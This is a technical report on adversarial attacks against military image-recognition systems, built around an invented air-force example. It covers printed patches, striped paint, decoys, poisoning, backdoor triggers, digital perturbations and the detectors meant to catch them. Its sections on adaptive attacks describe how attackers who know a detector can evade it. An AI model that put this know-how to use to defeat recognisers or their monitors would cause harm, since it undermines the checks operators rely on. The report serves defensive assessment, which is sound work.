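# Detecting and responding to adversarial attacks on image classifiers in defence operations

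## The recognition system and the ways it can be attacked

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to a picture, or to the object in front of the camera, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "truck", "aircraft" or "empty field". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from written descriptions of each object. Developers collect many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. The trained network often works very well but can still fail on a picture that a child could identify.

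The study of such failures is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace adversarial inputs to spam filters in 2004 and to neural networks for images in 2013. Armed forces adopted image recognition because their sensors collect more pictures than analysts can look at, and by 2022 they had used it in Iraq and Syria to find people and objects of interest, Alhajjar (2022) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-linked body. He argued that attacks are less likely to stay rare in military use than in civilian life, because a military opponent has the time and the ability to prepare them. Such systems are also most attractive in places too dangerous for soldiers, where the opponent has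 the most control over what the camera records.

This report uses an invented example throughout. An air force photographs a stretch of contested territory every day, and software cuts each day's photographs into 50,000 tiles. A recogniser (the deployed model that labels an image or finds objects in it) processes all of them. An opponent has attacked 50 of the tiles, or one in a thousand. At ten seconds a tile, people would need about 139 hours to check one day's tiles, which is a full shift for about seventeen analysts. So the recogniser checks the tiles first, and people look mainly at what it flags.

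### From the camera to the commander

A physical attack is anything the opponent does to the scene before the light reaches the lens. If a tile shows a military truck parked at the edge of a wood, the attack could be a printed sheet on the truck's roof, paint such as the stripes on some military trucks in Ukraine, or a plywood decoy in the next field. The opponent needs access to the object or the ground, but not to any computer.

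The sensor turns light into numbers, and an opponent can interfere with that measurement as well as with the truck. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists physical attacks that use projected light, others that work through the camera and two that use sound. Switching to infrared does not remove the vulnerability, since five of the attacks in the survey's table target infrared recognition of people.

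Next the aircraft sends the photograph to a ground station, where preprocessing software corrects, rescales and cuts it. An opponent who gets into this data path can change the numbers directly, which makes it a digital attack. He then has much finer control than paint allows, because haze, distance and the camera's own limits no longer blur his work. He also has to break into a military network first, and once inside he might do something cruder, such as deleting the tile. The preprocessing code is another way in. Vassilev and colleagues count control of source code among an attacker's possible capabilities and point out that the third-party libraries in it are often open source. (Preprocessing also causes errors without anybody's help. A truck on the border between two tiles becomes half a truck in each, unless the tiles overlap.)

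The tile then reaches the recogniser, which computes a score for "military truck", say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who interferes with this step has usually done so long before the flight, by tampering with the training data or the model itself. Many different parties supply the system's parts, and guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as components that may each have vulnerabilities.

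A threshold determines which tiles go to an analyst. If the operator has set it at 0.50, a tile scoring 0.62 enters the analyst's queue and a tile scoring 0.49 does not. An attack meant to hide a truck therefore only has to push the score below the threshold. The operator could lower the threshold to catch more trucks, but analysts would then have more false detections to clear. The threshold is also a stored setting, so an intruder with the right access could change it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks, which target the platform rather than the model, to ordinary cybersecurity. An operator who sees wrong labels has to consider both kinds of attack.

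The analyst opens the tile, compares it with other material and confirms or rejects the reported truck. An opponent can attack the analyst's attention by causing so many false finds that the analyst misses the true ones. The commander comes last, may receive only a line of text ("eleven trucks, edge of wood"), and decides on a strike, another flight or a change of route. By then the message probably no longer includes the score of 0.62 or any other sign that the identification is uncertain.

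The UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) *Machine learning principles* treat the model as one component of a larger system. The NCSC asks designers to work out what would happen downstream if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice. It warns that nobody can rely on the model to report its own errors, which matters a good deal for the invented air force.

### Labels, boxes and silence

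A classifier in the strict sense gives one answer for a whole image. Given a tile showing three trucks and a tractor, it might return "vehicles present" and a score. An object detector examines many candidate rectangles of different sizes and gives each a label and a score, so for the same tile it would ideally return four labelled boxes. A commander who needs to know how many vehicles there are and where they are will want a detector.

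Most research on these attacks concerns the classification of whole images rather than object detection. Of the ten earlier surveys that Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare with their own, one covered object detection, and four of the 65 physical attacks in their table target vehicle detection. Vassilev and colleagues regard object detection as harder to attack than classification, because the alteration has to work in multiple boxes at different scales. A high success rate against a classifier in a laboratory is therefore fairly weak evidence about a system that detects trucks from the air.

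If an attack pushes the truck's score below the threshold, the system draws no box and adds no tile to the queue, and the picture joins the tens of thousands that nobody opens. Spot checks help only a little. An analyst who opened 500 random tiles a day, at ten seconds each, would spend nearly an hour and a half on them and come across an attacked tile once every two days on average, and would still have to notice that something was wrong with it.

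Unlike a hidden vehicle, a decoy produces an error that an analyst can see. If the analyst rejects the false detection, only a minute of work is lost. If not, the air force may use a sortie or a missile on plywood, or move units away from where it needs them. Either way, the false detection leaves a tile, a box and a score that somebody can review later. When an attack successfully hides a truck, there may be no sign of trouble until another source reports it.

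Mislabelling can hide an object or make it act like a decoy, depending on what users have asked the system to report. Alhajjar lists dangers including an explosive device labelled as a rock, an enemy fighter jet labelled as a bird and friendly combat vehicles labelled as enemy ones. If users haven't asked for rocks or birds, the device and the jet are effectively hidden. The friendly vehicles act like decoys because the system reports them as enemy vehicles, but they have people inside.

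### Why a small change can alter the answer

A tile of 500 by 500 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, is a list of 750,000 numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with 750,000 dimensions. Training in effect divides that space with borders, called decision boundaries, that separate "truck" from "no truck". The training pictures determine the position of a boundary only roughly, and only in the parts of the space where those pictures lie. The boundary may therefore differ from the one a person would draw, and it may pass very close to a picture that a person would easily recognise as a truck.

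A change that looks like faint noise can move a picture across the boundary, even though actual noise of that strength almost never would. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the model just adds up a contribution from each of the 750,000 numbers, and a change too faint to see in one of them moves the total by 0.00001, up or down. An opponent who makes all the changes push the same way moves the total by 7.5. Random noise of the same strength pushes both ways, so most of it cancels and the total typically moves by about 0.009. Real networks are not simple sums, so this explanation is only approximate.

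Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on "non-robust features", which are pixel patterns that help to separate the labels but do not match human perception. If a network has come to depend on a texture that happens to occur with trucks, an opponent can remove the texture without changing how the truck looks to a person.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues put the gap between person and machine into a formal definition. Let x be the original picture and x* the altered one, f₁ the model and f₂ a human annotator. Then x* is an adversarial example if

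f₁(x*) ≠ f₁(x), while f₂(x*) = f₂(x),

and if the distance between the two pictures, measured on the features that the human perceives, stays below a chosen limit δ. The model's answer changes and the person's does not. A really good plywood truck falls outside this definition, since it takes in the person too. Anyone running a recogniser in a war has to count it all the same, because the message to the commander is just as wrong.

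A patch is a printed area, often garish, that sits on or near the object. Unlike faint noise, it changes a small part of the image a great deal. People notice the patch and ignore it as a sticker, but the network has no separate step for ignoring stickers, and the patterns in the patch can outweigh everything else in the tile. Vassilev and colleagues report that printed spectacle frames have misled face recognition and that black and white stickers have misled a road sign classifier. Outdoors, a patch has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, which is much harder to achieve than altering a stored file.

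### What the opponent knows, and when he acts

NIST and the NCSC classify attacks in broadly compatible ways. The NCSC names evasion (an input designed to cause a failure), poisoning (malicious data in the training process) and privacy attacks (queries that extract confidential information about the model or its training data). Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. In their terms, whoever altered the 50 tiles, by paint or by intrusion, carried out an evasion attack that violates the system's integrity. They treat availability attacks separately, as these are meant to make the system slow or useless rather than wrong in a chosen way.

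What an attacker can do depends heavily on what he knows about the model. In a white-box attack he knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, which testers make to prepare for the worst case. In a black-box attack he has no access to the model's inner workings, but he may be able to submit images and read the outputs, in which case recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a gray-box attack he has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

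Few opponents will get to submit pictures to a military recogniser. They can instead prepare an attack on a substitute model and count on transferability, the tendency of an input that defeats one model to defeat others too. The NCSC points out that if opponents learn which open-source model a system was built on, they can use the same model as their substitute, which makes their attack more likely to transfer. Privacy attacks also matter because they can give opponents a copy of the model to practise on. A drone that carries its recogniser on board could give them the original if it comes down in territory they hold.

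In an adaptive attack, the opponent designs the attack with knowledge of the defence in use, including any attack detector, which raises an alarm when an input or a run of inputs looks attacked. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and were then broken by stronger ones. Readers of any published success rate for a defence therefore have reason to ask whether the testers let the attacker know about the defence.

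Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The opponent inserts or alters training pictures, or tampers with the model directly, and the damage shows up when the model is used. Alina Oprea, one of the taxonomy's authors, said in a NIST news item on an earlier edition that control of "a few dozen training samples" can be enough. Some poisoning makes a model perform worse overall, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching that.

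A backdoor is harder to detect. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (2024), a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes it as an addition that leaves the model operating normally until it receives a specific input. For the invented air force, this input, called the trigger, might be a marking on a vehicle's roof. A test on 10,000 clean tiles would show nothing unusual, because none of them would contain the marking. The attack takes effort, because the opponent needs access to the training data, the code or the model, and must later get the trigger in front of the camera.

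### Errors that nobody caused

Recognisers can also go wrong without an opponent. Distribution shift is a difference, whatever its cause, between the images a system meets in use and those developers trained it on. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives the examples of another climate, night instead of day, and a sensor with a different position or resolution. Such a shift is likely to reduce performance in the field and, in unusual cases, cause unpredictable behaviour. Confidence scores offer limited protection because a model can assign a high score to a wrong answer.

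A shift and an attack can look the same to an operator. The NCSC names both as possible causes of a sudden rise in errors. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a September 2026 study for the British foreign ministry, also finds that ordinary malfunction is hard to tell from deliberate attack, and warns that this ambiguity can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. If the invented system starts to miss trucks on the morning after the first snow, the snow is the obvious explanation, but an opponent might well have used the weather forecast to time an attack for that morning.

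The people running the system may have to act before they know whether an enemy or a natural condition such as snow caused the problem. Either can cause a major incident, which is one serious enough to need special coordination, a named leader and senior decisions.

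## Which attacks to expect in the field

The people who run a recogniser cannot watch for every attack, so they have to decide which ones their opponent is likely to try. For example, a check for altered image files won't detect a tarpaulin over a truck. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report from the early 2020s by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, recommends a threat assessment that covers whether the opponent wants to interfere with the mission, what he could plausibly do to the model's outputs, what that would cost him, and which countermeasures exist and what they cost. The invented air force can assume that its opponent wants to hide his trucks. It can be less sure that he would attack the recogniser, since he could park them under trees instead.

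### What secrecy is worth

Keeping a model secret would greatly reduce the risk to an air force if attacks only worked for people who had a copy of it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether attackers need a copy, using a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. The network labelled 73% of clean pictures correctly. The team attacked it with different amounts of knowledge about its training data and general design. In every case the attacker could change every pixel of the stored picture.

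| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The whole model (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Even a black-box attacker, who knew nothing about the network, reduced its accuracy to only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. Blurring the attacker's own training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised accuracy under attack to only 20%.

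These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The team chose a weak network because it was quick to train, and publicly available models did much better on the same pictures. They also suspected that the black-box attack worked so well because CIFAR-10 is very uniform, which would make the attacker's substitute model closely resemble the target. An opponent who has to collect and label aerial photographs would probably build a worse substitute. Zhang and colleagues warned that results would vary from case to case and recommended that the US Department of Defense run similar tests on the models it uses.

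They still advised keeping the model's parameters and training data secret, which seems right. But in their test, complete secrecy made a difference of only ten percentage points in accuracy, so an air force should not assume it is safe just because nobody has stolen its model.

### Why RAND rated the risk as low

The same team also tried an attack on a real vehicle, using printed patches designed with full knowledge of three recognisers. They drove a Jeep with the patches around a high-desert property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), then ran the video through the recognisers. In an earlier digital test, the patches had cut detection rates to nearly zero. On the real Jeep they worked only at low altitude, because above roughly 100 feet (30 metres) the pattern was too small in the picture to have any effect.

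The trial was rough, since none of the recognisers had a label for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The report gives an approximate height at which the effect stopped, rather than a success rate at each height. Still, the same limit should apply to other patches, because a camera cannot capture detail smaller than its pixels. If one pixel in the invented air force's tiles covers ten centimetres of ground, a patch of 1.2 by 0.8 metres appears as 12 by 8 pixels, and most of its designed detail is lost.

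Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at the distances they thought plausible for military surveillance, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle. They added that a moving vehicle would be hard to hide from video anyway. At 30 frames a second, even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, the recogniser would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which is probably wrong, because consecutive frames are almost identical and a patch that works in one will tend to work in the next. The argument also doesn't apply to the invented air force, which takes photographs only once a day.

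The team also studied synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night. In a simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut the recogniser's mean average precision, a standard score that measures how well it places and labels boxes around objects, from 57% to 32%. Retraining on pictures with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, so they might draw attention to the vehicles an opponent is trying to hide.

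The report concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. These attacks require a lot of knowledge, many of the ways to deliver them are impractical, and the opponent often has a cheaper method that works better. The team thinks combining several sensors would reduce the risk further. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the results were cherry-picked.

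However, the finding only concerns hiding. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, and they did not assess digital attacks because an attacker would have to break in first. The finding also depends on altitude. Distance gives a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet a good deal of protection, but it does not do the same for a small drone closing on a truck.

### The 2026 trials

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches on the roof of a car and strips laid on the ground around it. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the recogniser, which was based on YOLOv3, an object-detection model from 2018. In simulation, the strips lowered the model's confidence that an object was present by 85.5% on average, compared with 72.6% for the roof patch.

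Outdoors, roof patches worked better than strips around the car, the reverse of the simulation result. Seen from about 40 metres up, cars with roof patches kept between 20% and 34% of their normal confidence score, while cars with strips around them kept 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch did better because it moves with the car and stays in view, whereas strips on the ground lose their effect when the viewing angle changes or they are slightly misplaced. A defender relying on the simulation would have checked the ground beside the vehicles rather than their roofs.

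Even in simulation, which attack works best depends on the measure. The roof patch reduced mean average precision from 56% to 6.0%, and the strips reduced it to 7.5%. A random, unoptimised pattern on the roof reduced it to 20%, so most of the drop in that test came from covering the roof with something unusual.

The outdoor trial has no such random patch for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of a large sheet of paper on a car. It also reports average confidence, although an operator would want to know the number of missed vehicles. From a drone at about 60 metres, roof patches reduced confidence to between 21% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car and the light. With the invented air force's threshold of 0.50, a truck that normally scores 0.95 would fall to 0.20 in the worst case and vanish from the queue. In the best case it would fall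 to 0.71, and analysts would still see it. The trial used three cars and one model. The caption of the outdoor results cites a 2022 paper by Andrew Du and colleagues, who likewise put patches on and near cars, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, paid much more attention to controls. They simulated aerial images of vehicles with optimised decals on their roofs, then repeated the test with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. Across four object-detection models, the optimised decals hid between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles that the model had found without a decal, and the ordinary marking hid between 1.1% and 4.9%. In the most extreme case the figures were 5.3% and 4.9%, so the optimisation added almost nothing. By their figures, the presence of a marking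 accounts for about a third to nine tenths of the apparent effect, depending on the model and the decal.

However, the optimised decals did much better than the ordinary marking against several models that label each pixel instead of drawing boxes. The largest gain was nearly 60 percentage points, although that model had found only 27% of the vehicles to begin with.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that corresponded to low drone flights over full-size ones. They had 21 pairs of pictures, with and without the decal, inside the range of heights they had simulated. The recogniser found the vehicle in all of them. From zero successes in 21 attempts they calculated an upper limit on the true success rate:

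p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

If the decal worked 13.3% of the time, a run of 21 failures would happen about once in twenty trials, so the trial excludes higher rates with 95% confidence. It does not exclude the 12.1% rate that the simulation had given for views from nearly overhead. The trial found no transfer from simulation to print, but it was too small to show that there is none. This calculation also treats the 21 pairs as independent, although they came from only seven camera positions. If only the positions count as independent, the limit rises to about 35%.

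The only success came at a closer distance than the limit covers. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a proper test would need on the order of a hundred pairs. They also warn against citing their limit as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors, where paint, air and aircraft movement differ from those in a test with a toy car on a driveway.

The trials' results on altitude are mostly consistent. In the simulation, the decal's success rate against one of the pixel-labelling models fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to less than 4% at 50 to 63 metres. This fits the Jeep trial quite well. Woo and Lee's results at 40 and 60 metres fit less well, possibly because they measured falls in confidence rather than missed vehicles. None of these trials shows that a printed patch works from the height of a surveillance aircraft.

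### If the opponent can change the image file

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, TNO, 2024) describes tests of a digital attack that adds a faint pattern to the whole image. The tests used public video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun and a pickup truck, filmed from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. The pattern changed each pixel by at most about 3% of its range, and a person would be unlikely to notice it.

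A single pattern worked in conditions it had not been trained for. A pattern trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres reduced the recogniser's median mean average precision by more than 95% at the other distances. A pattern trained on two of the vehicles did the same for the other seven. Both results are much stronger than any achieved with the printed patches, and they bear directly on military vehicles. Defenders therefore cannot assume that an attacker needs pictures of every vehicle at every range.

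But the opponent needs the full model to design the pattern, and access to the camera or its output to use it. Van Lier and colleagues suggest he might get the model from an insider, by theft or from captured equipment. They consider a successful attack of this kind generally unlikely because military systems have several layers of security, but they warn that the consequences could be severe. They added their patterns to recorded video and did not test printed ones.

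### Striped trucks

While researchers were testing optimised patches, Russian forces in Ukraine started painting trucks with bold black and white stripes. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that pictures of the trucks appeared in 2026, as Ukraine stepped up drone strikes on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. With some of these drones, such as the US-made Hornet, the operator reportedly picks a target, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies the attack itself. Later pictures showed a truck with black and white swirls instead of stripes. According to an *Economist* article that Infobae carried in Spanish, some Russian drones have similar paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify.

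The stripes on the Russian trucks resemble the dazzle camouflage that the Royal Navy used in the First World War to make a ship's speed and heading harder to judge, but their suspected purpose is to confuse image recognition models. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model would certainly perform worse on such patterns if its training pictures did not include them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin likewise said that the trucks no longer look like the ones the model was trained on. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because the other side can retrain its model on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. The Russians could then change the paint, and the model would need retraining again.

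Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, confirmed only part of this. Its spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but gave no specifics. Brave1 claims in the *Economist* article that Ukraine is adapting faster, but it has an obvious interest in saying so and would be unlikely to disclose that the stripes were working.

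In an earlier case, pictures from 2023 showed Russian military aircraft parked with tyres on their wings. RFE/RL reports that the following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She presumably had access to tests but gave no numbers.

Neither article reports a measured effect of the stripes. Nobody has published how often a drone's recogniser missed a striped truck compared with a green one, or how many striped trucks survived. Russian forces keep painting the stripes, but this is weak evidence that the stripes work, since armies also keep using measures that only seem to help.

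The stripes also have drawbacks. People can see them easily, perhaps more easily than ordinary green paint, and according to the *Economist* article, human operators still steer most combat drones. Paint also does not remove an engine's heat, so a thermal camera would probably show a striped truck much as it shows any other. The tactic makes most sense where the opponent relies on visible-light cameras and on software with little human checking.

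### Why crude paint may matter more than optimised patterns

Crude paint creates a distribution shift rather than exploiting a particular model, as an optimised patch does. The painter needs no knowledge of the recogniser, so keeping the recogniser secret does not protect against this attack. The same paint may also defeat several recognisers if their developers trained them on similar images of similar trucks.

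Broad stripes also survive distance better than fine patterns. At ten centimetres per pixel, a stripe half a metre wide is still five pixels across, while the small details of a printed patch blur into an average colour. The paint covers the whole vehicle, so it does not depend on one viewing angle. A crew can apply it in an afternoon with materials it already has, so it is one of the cheaper methods that Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

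The 2026 experiments offer some support for this view. In Woo and Lee's simulation, a random roof pattern caused most of the attack's effect, and Shrestha and colleagues found that an ordinary cargo marking caused a large share of the failures. However, that marking hid fewer than one vehicle in twenty from any object-detection model, so it would protect few trucks. Whole-vehicle stripes are a bigger change than a cargo marking, but we don't know how much bigger their effect is.

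The main counterargument is that a defender with enough pictures of striped trucks can retrain the model to recognise them, and the paint then stops working. But retraining takes time, and someone first has to notice that the recogniser is missing trucks. The invented air force could miss 50 trucks a day for weeks before it had any striped examples to train on, because the recogniser would not have shown those tiles to an analyst. An operator who only watches for signs of optimised patterns could therefore miss the most likely attack.

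### Ranking the attacks

The table starts with the attacks that the fictional air force should most expect, based on how little access they require and whether anyone has seen them in use.

| Attack | What the opponent needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Materials and ground he controls | Common in war; little measured evidence about recognisers |
| Crude paint and added objects | His own vehicles | Seen on Russian trucks and aircraft; no published effect |
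| Optimised printed patches | His own vehicles, plus the model or a good substitute | Lower confidence at 40 to 60 metres (Woo and Lee); no success in 21 pairs (Shrestha and colleagues); no effect above about 30 metres (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Changes to image data | Entry to the data path, plus the model | Precision down by over 95% on recorded video (van Lier and colleagues) |

Decoys are the attack to expect first because armies already use them against people and radar, and an opponent can try them on an image classifier without knowing any machine learning theory. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes Russian strike packages in which unarmed drones carry a lens that makes them look like armed ones on radar, so the defender fires expensive interceptors at them. This is evidence about air defence, not image recognition. Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and now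 runs a company that makes decoys. He has a commercial reason to talk up their effect, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

Ranking the attacks by possible damage would change the order. Someone who paints trucks can affect only the tiles in which those trucks appear, perhaps 50 a day, while an intruder in the data path could alter all 50,000. The air force in this example should therefore spend most of its monitoring effort on strange-looking vehicles and decoys, and keep ordinary network security strong enough that the data-path intrusion in the last row stays unlikely. The table omits poisoning because the defender has to look for it in the training data and the model rather than in the day's pictures.

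This ranking rests on small trials, old models and news photographs. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is addressing this gap through its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). SABER aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to test them, for military equipment that uses AI. DARPA's stated reason is that the operational risk from such attacks is largely unknown. Results from a red team working on real equipment, at realistic distances and with proper controls, would be much better evidence than anything in the table, though armed forces may well keep the most useful results secret.

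## Checking individual images for signs of attack

The invented air force now knows which attacks to expect, but its analysts cannot check 50,000 tiles a day for them, so it wants an attack detector to do this. Researchers have published many such detectors since the mid-2010s, often with detection rates above 90%, but other researchers have since defeated a large share of them. The value of a published result depends mostly on which attacks the developers tested.

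### A score and a threshold

Almost all attack detectors take the same form. The software computes a score s(x) for an image x, with higher scores for stranger images, and raises an alarm if

s(x) > τ

Developers usually set the threshold τ using clean images, because they cannot know what future attacks will look like. They pick a false alarm rate, compute the scores of a collection of clean images, and place τ so that only that share of the scores lies above it. If the air force picks 1% and uses 10,000 clean tiles, τ goes just below the 100 highest scores.

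*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector of this form called SAEgis. It protects a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words. SAEgis scores each picture by counting the attack-related features that the picture activates inside the model. The team set the threshold using 100 clean pictures and aimed for a false alarm rate of 2%, so the two or three highest-scoring pictures determined the threshold.

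A threshold set on one kind of picture may not suit another. When the team prepared SAEgis on medical pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs, it caught every attacked picture, but precision (the share of alarms that were correct) fell to 82% for one attack. The test had 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures, so this meant 22 false alarms, eleven times the target. After a similar change of pictures, a simpler detector that the team used for comparison raised an alarm on every clean picture. The invented air force could see a similar rise in false alarms if it set its threshold in summer and then snow fell.

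The calibration tiles also have to be free of attacked images, which is harder to guarantee in a war. Suppose the air force calibrates on an ordinary day's 50,000 tiles, without knowing that the opponent has attacked 50 of them, and sets the threshold to give only ten alarms a day. If the attacked tiles have the highest scores, only ten of them will exceed the threshold and the other 40 will pass. Photographs of friendly territory would be safer to use, but they show different ground and different vehicles.

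### Comparing the answer before and after processing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2018), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed running the recogniser on the original picture and again on simplified copies of it, for example one with fewer colour levels and one with light smoothing. If the answers differ a lot, the detector raises an alarm. The score is

s(x) = maxₖ ‖p(x) − p(qₖ(x))‖₁

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the recogniser assigns to the possible labels, and qₖ(x) is the k-th simplified copy. The double bars mean adding up the differences for each label, ignoring their signs. The result lies between 0 and 2.

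Suppose a recogniser with two labels gives a clean truck tile 0.95 for "truck" and 0.05 for "no truck", then 0.92 and 0.08 after smoothing. The score is the sum of the two changes, 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. An attacked tile might get 0.30 and 0.70 before smoothing and 0.85 and 0.15 after, for a score of 1.10. The idea is that a faint digital attack depends on exact pixel values, which even light smoothing partly destroys, while a real truck still looks like a truck.

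Each altered copy of an image requires another run of the recogniser. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured the added time in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. Their detector condenses a model's responses to 70 general text descriptions into 43 numbers, some of which record how the responses change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. Processing the original and three altered copies took about 29 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 6 for a detector that used only the model's confidence. For 50,000 tiles, that is 24 minutes instead of five. This would be fast enough for a ground station, but it might be too slow for a small drone that has to react to live video.

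The altered copies improved detection. In a test on one attack, adding the before-and-after measurements to the basic ones raised the detection rate from 74% to 88% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The complete detector reached 93%.

However, this approach seems badly suited to physical attacks. A printed patch that works from the air already works despite the effects of haze, the lens and the sensor, so a little more blur is unlikely to stop it. Smoothing affects striped paint even less. The recogniser would then give the same wrong answer each time and the score would stay low. Smoothing could also cause false alarms on small objects, because it may remove a real motorcycle only a few pixels wide.

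### Distance from the known classes

A neural network turns a picture into a long list of internal numbers, called features, before it computes a label. Pictures of trucks tend to produce similar features. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this to measure how far a new picture lies from everything the network knows. In its basic form, written so that a higher score means a stranger picture, the Mahalanobis score is

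s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The developers run the training pictures through the network and record the features h(x). They compute the average μ_c of the features for each class c and the covariance matrix Σ across all classes, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. For a new picture, the software computes the distance from its features to each class average and keeps the smallest.

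The Σ⁻¹ term scales each difference by how much that feature normally varies. If one feature typically varies by 2 and another by 0.1, then, ignoring correlations, a departure of 1 adds (1/2)² = 0.25 to the score for the first feature and (1/0.1)² = 100 for the second.

This adds little computation, since the recogniser has to compute the features anyway. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's timings, a Mahalanobis detector took about a quarter of a millisecond longer per picture than the confidence check. But the detector needs access to the recogniser's internals, which a contractor may refuse to give.

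The score also measures strangeness of any kind, so a new type of tractor or a flooded road could score high. A good plywood truck could score low, because its features may be close to the average for trucks.

Published results for informed attackers differ widely. In the response-profile paper, attacks that took the detector into account left a Mahalanobis detector with an AUC of 64% to 77%. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked picture scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.) *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports an AUC between 0.6% and 16% for a simplified Mahalanobis score that ignores correlations. An AUC near zero means the attacked pictures almost always looked more normal to the detector than the clean ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, this detector caught at most 1.4% of the attacks.

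The two papers used different recognisers and different versions of the score, which may explain part of the gap. It still seems likely that the attacks in the response-profile paper were weaker. If so, the AUC of 77% to 86% it reports for its own detector under attack is probably too high as well.

### A second model trained to spot attacks

Developers can also train a separate model on clean and attacked pictures to tell them apart. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics for each picture, covering its fine detail, edges and texture. A very small classifier, with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, then uses them to decide whether the picture looks attacked. This detector needs nothing from the recogniser, so it would work with a contractor's sealed product.

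FeatureLens classified 97.8% to 99.85% of pictures correctly when the test used the type of attack it had trained on, and 86% to 99.6% when the test used another type. Half the pictures in each test set had been attacked, and the accuracy figures do not show the false alarm rate. At 97.8% accuracy, the false alarm rate could be as high as 4.4%, or about 2,200 false alarms a day for the invented air force. Yang and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

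The detector in *Learning to Verify* is a second copy of the recogniser, called a verifier. Its developers trained it to recover the correct label from pictures attacked so as to mislead both models. In use, the recogniser assigns a label ŷ, and the score depends on how strongly the verifier agrees:

s(x) = 1 − p_v(ŷ | x)

If the recogniser labels a tile "no truck" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. The verifier adds one network run per picture, and the whole check took 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds on the small pictures in the test.

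Here the attackers did know about the detector. Each test used 1,000 attacks that had succeeded against the recogniser. When the attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 steps, the verifier caught 39% to 47% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%. It did about as well against two attack procedures that were not used in its training as against the one that was.

When the attackers faced a limit on the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel, the detection rate was 62% on one collection of pictures but only 2.7% and 2.4% on the other two. Those two rates are below the false alarm rate, so an alarm on those collections would be weak evidence that a picture was clean. This is a serious weakness because an opponent has no reason to keep to the kind of limit the developers had in mind.

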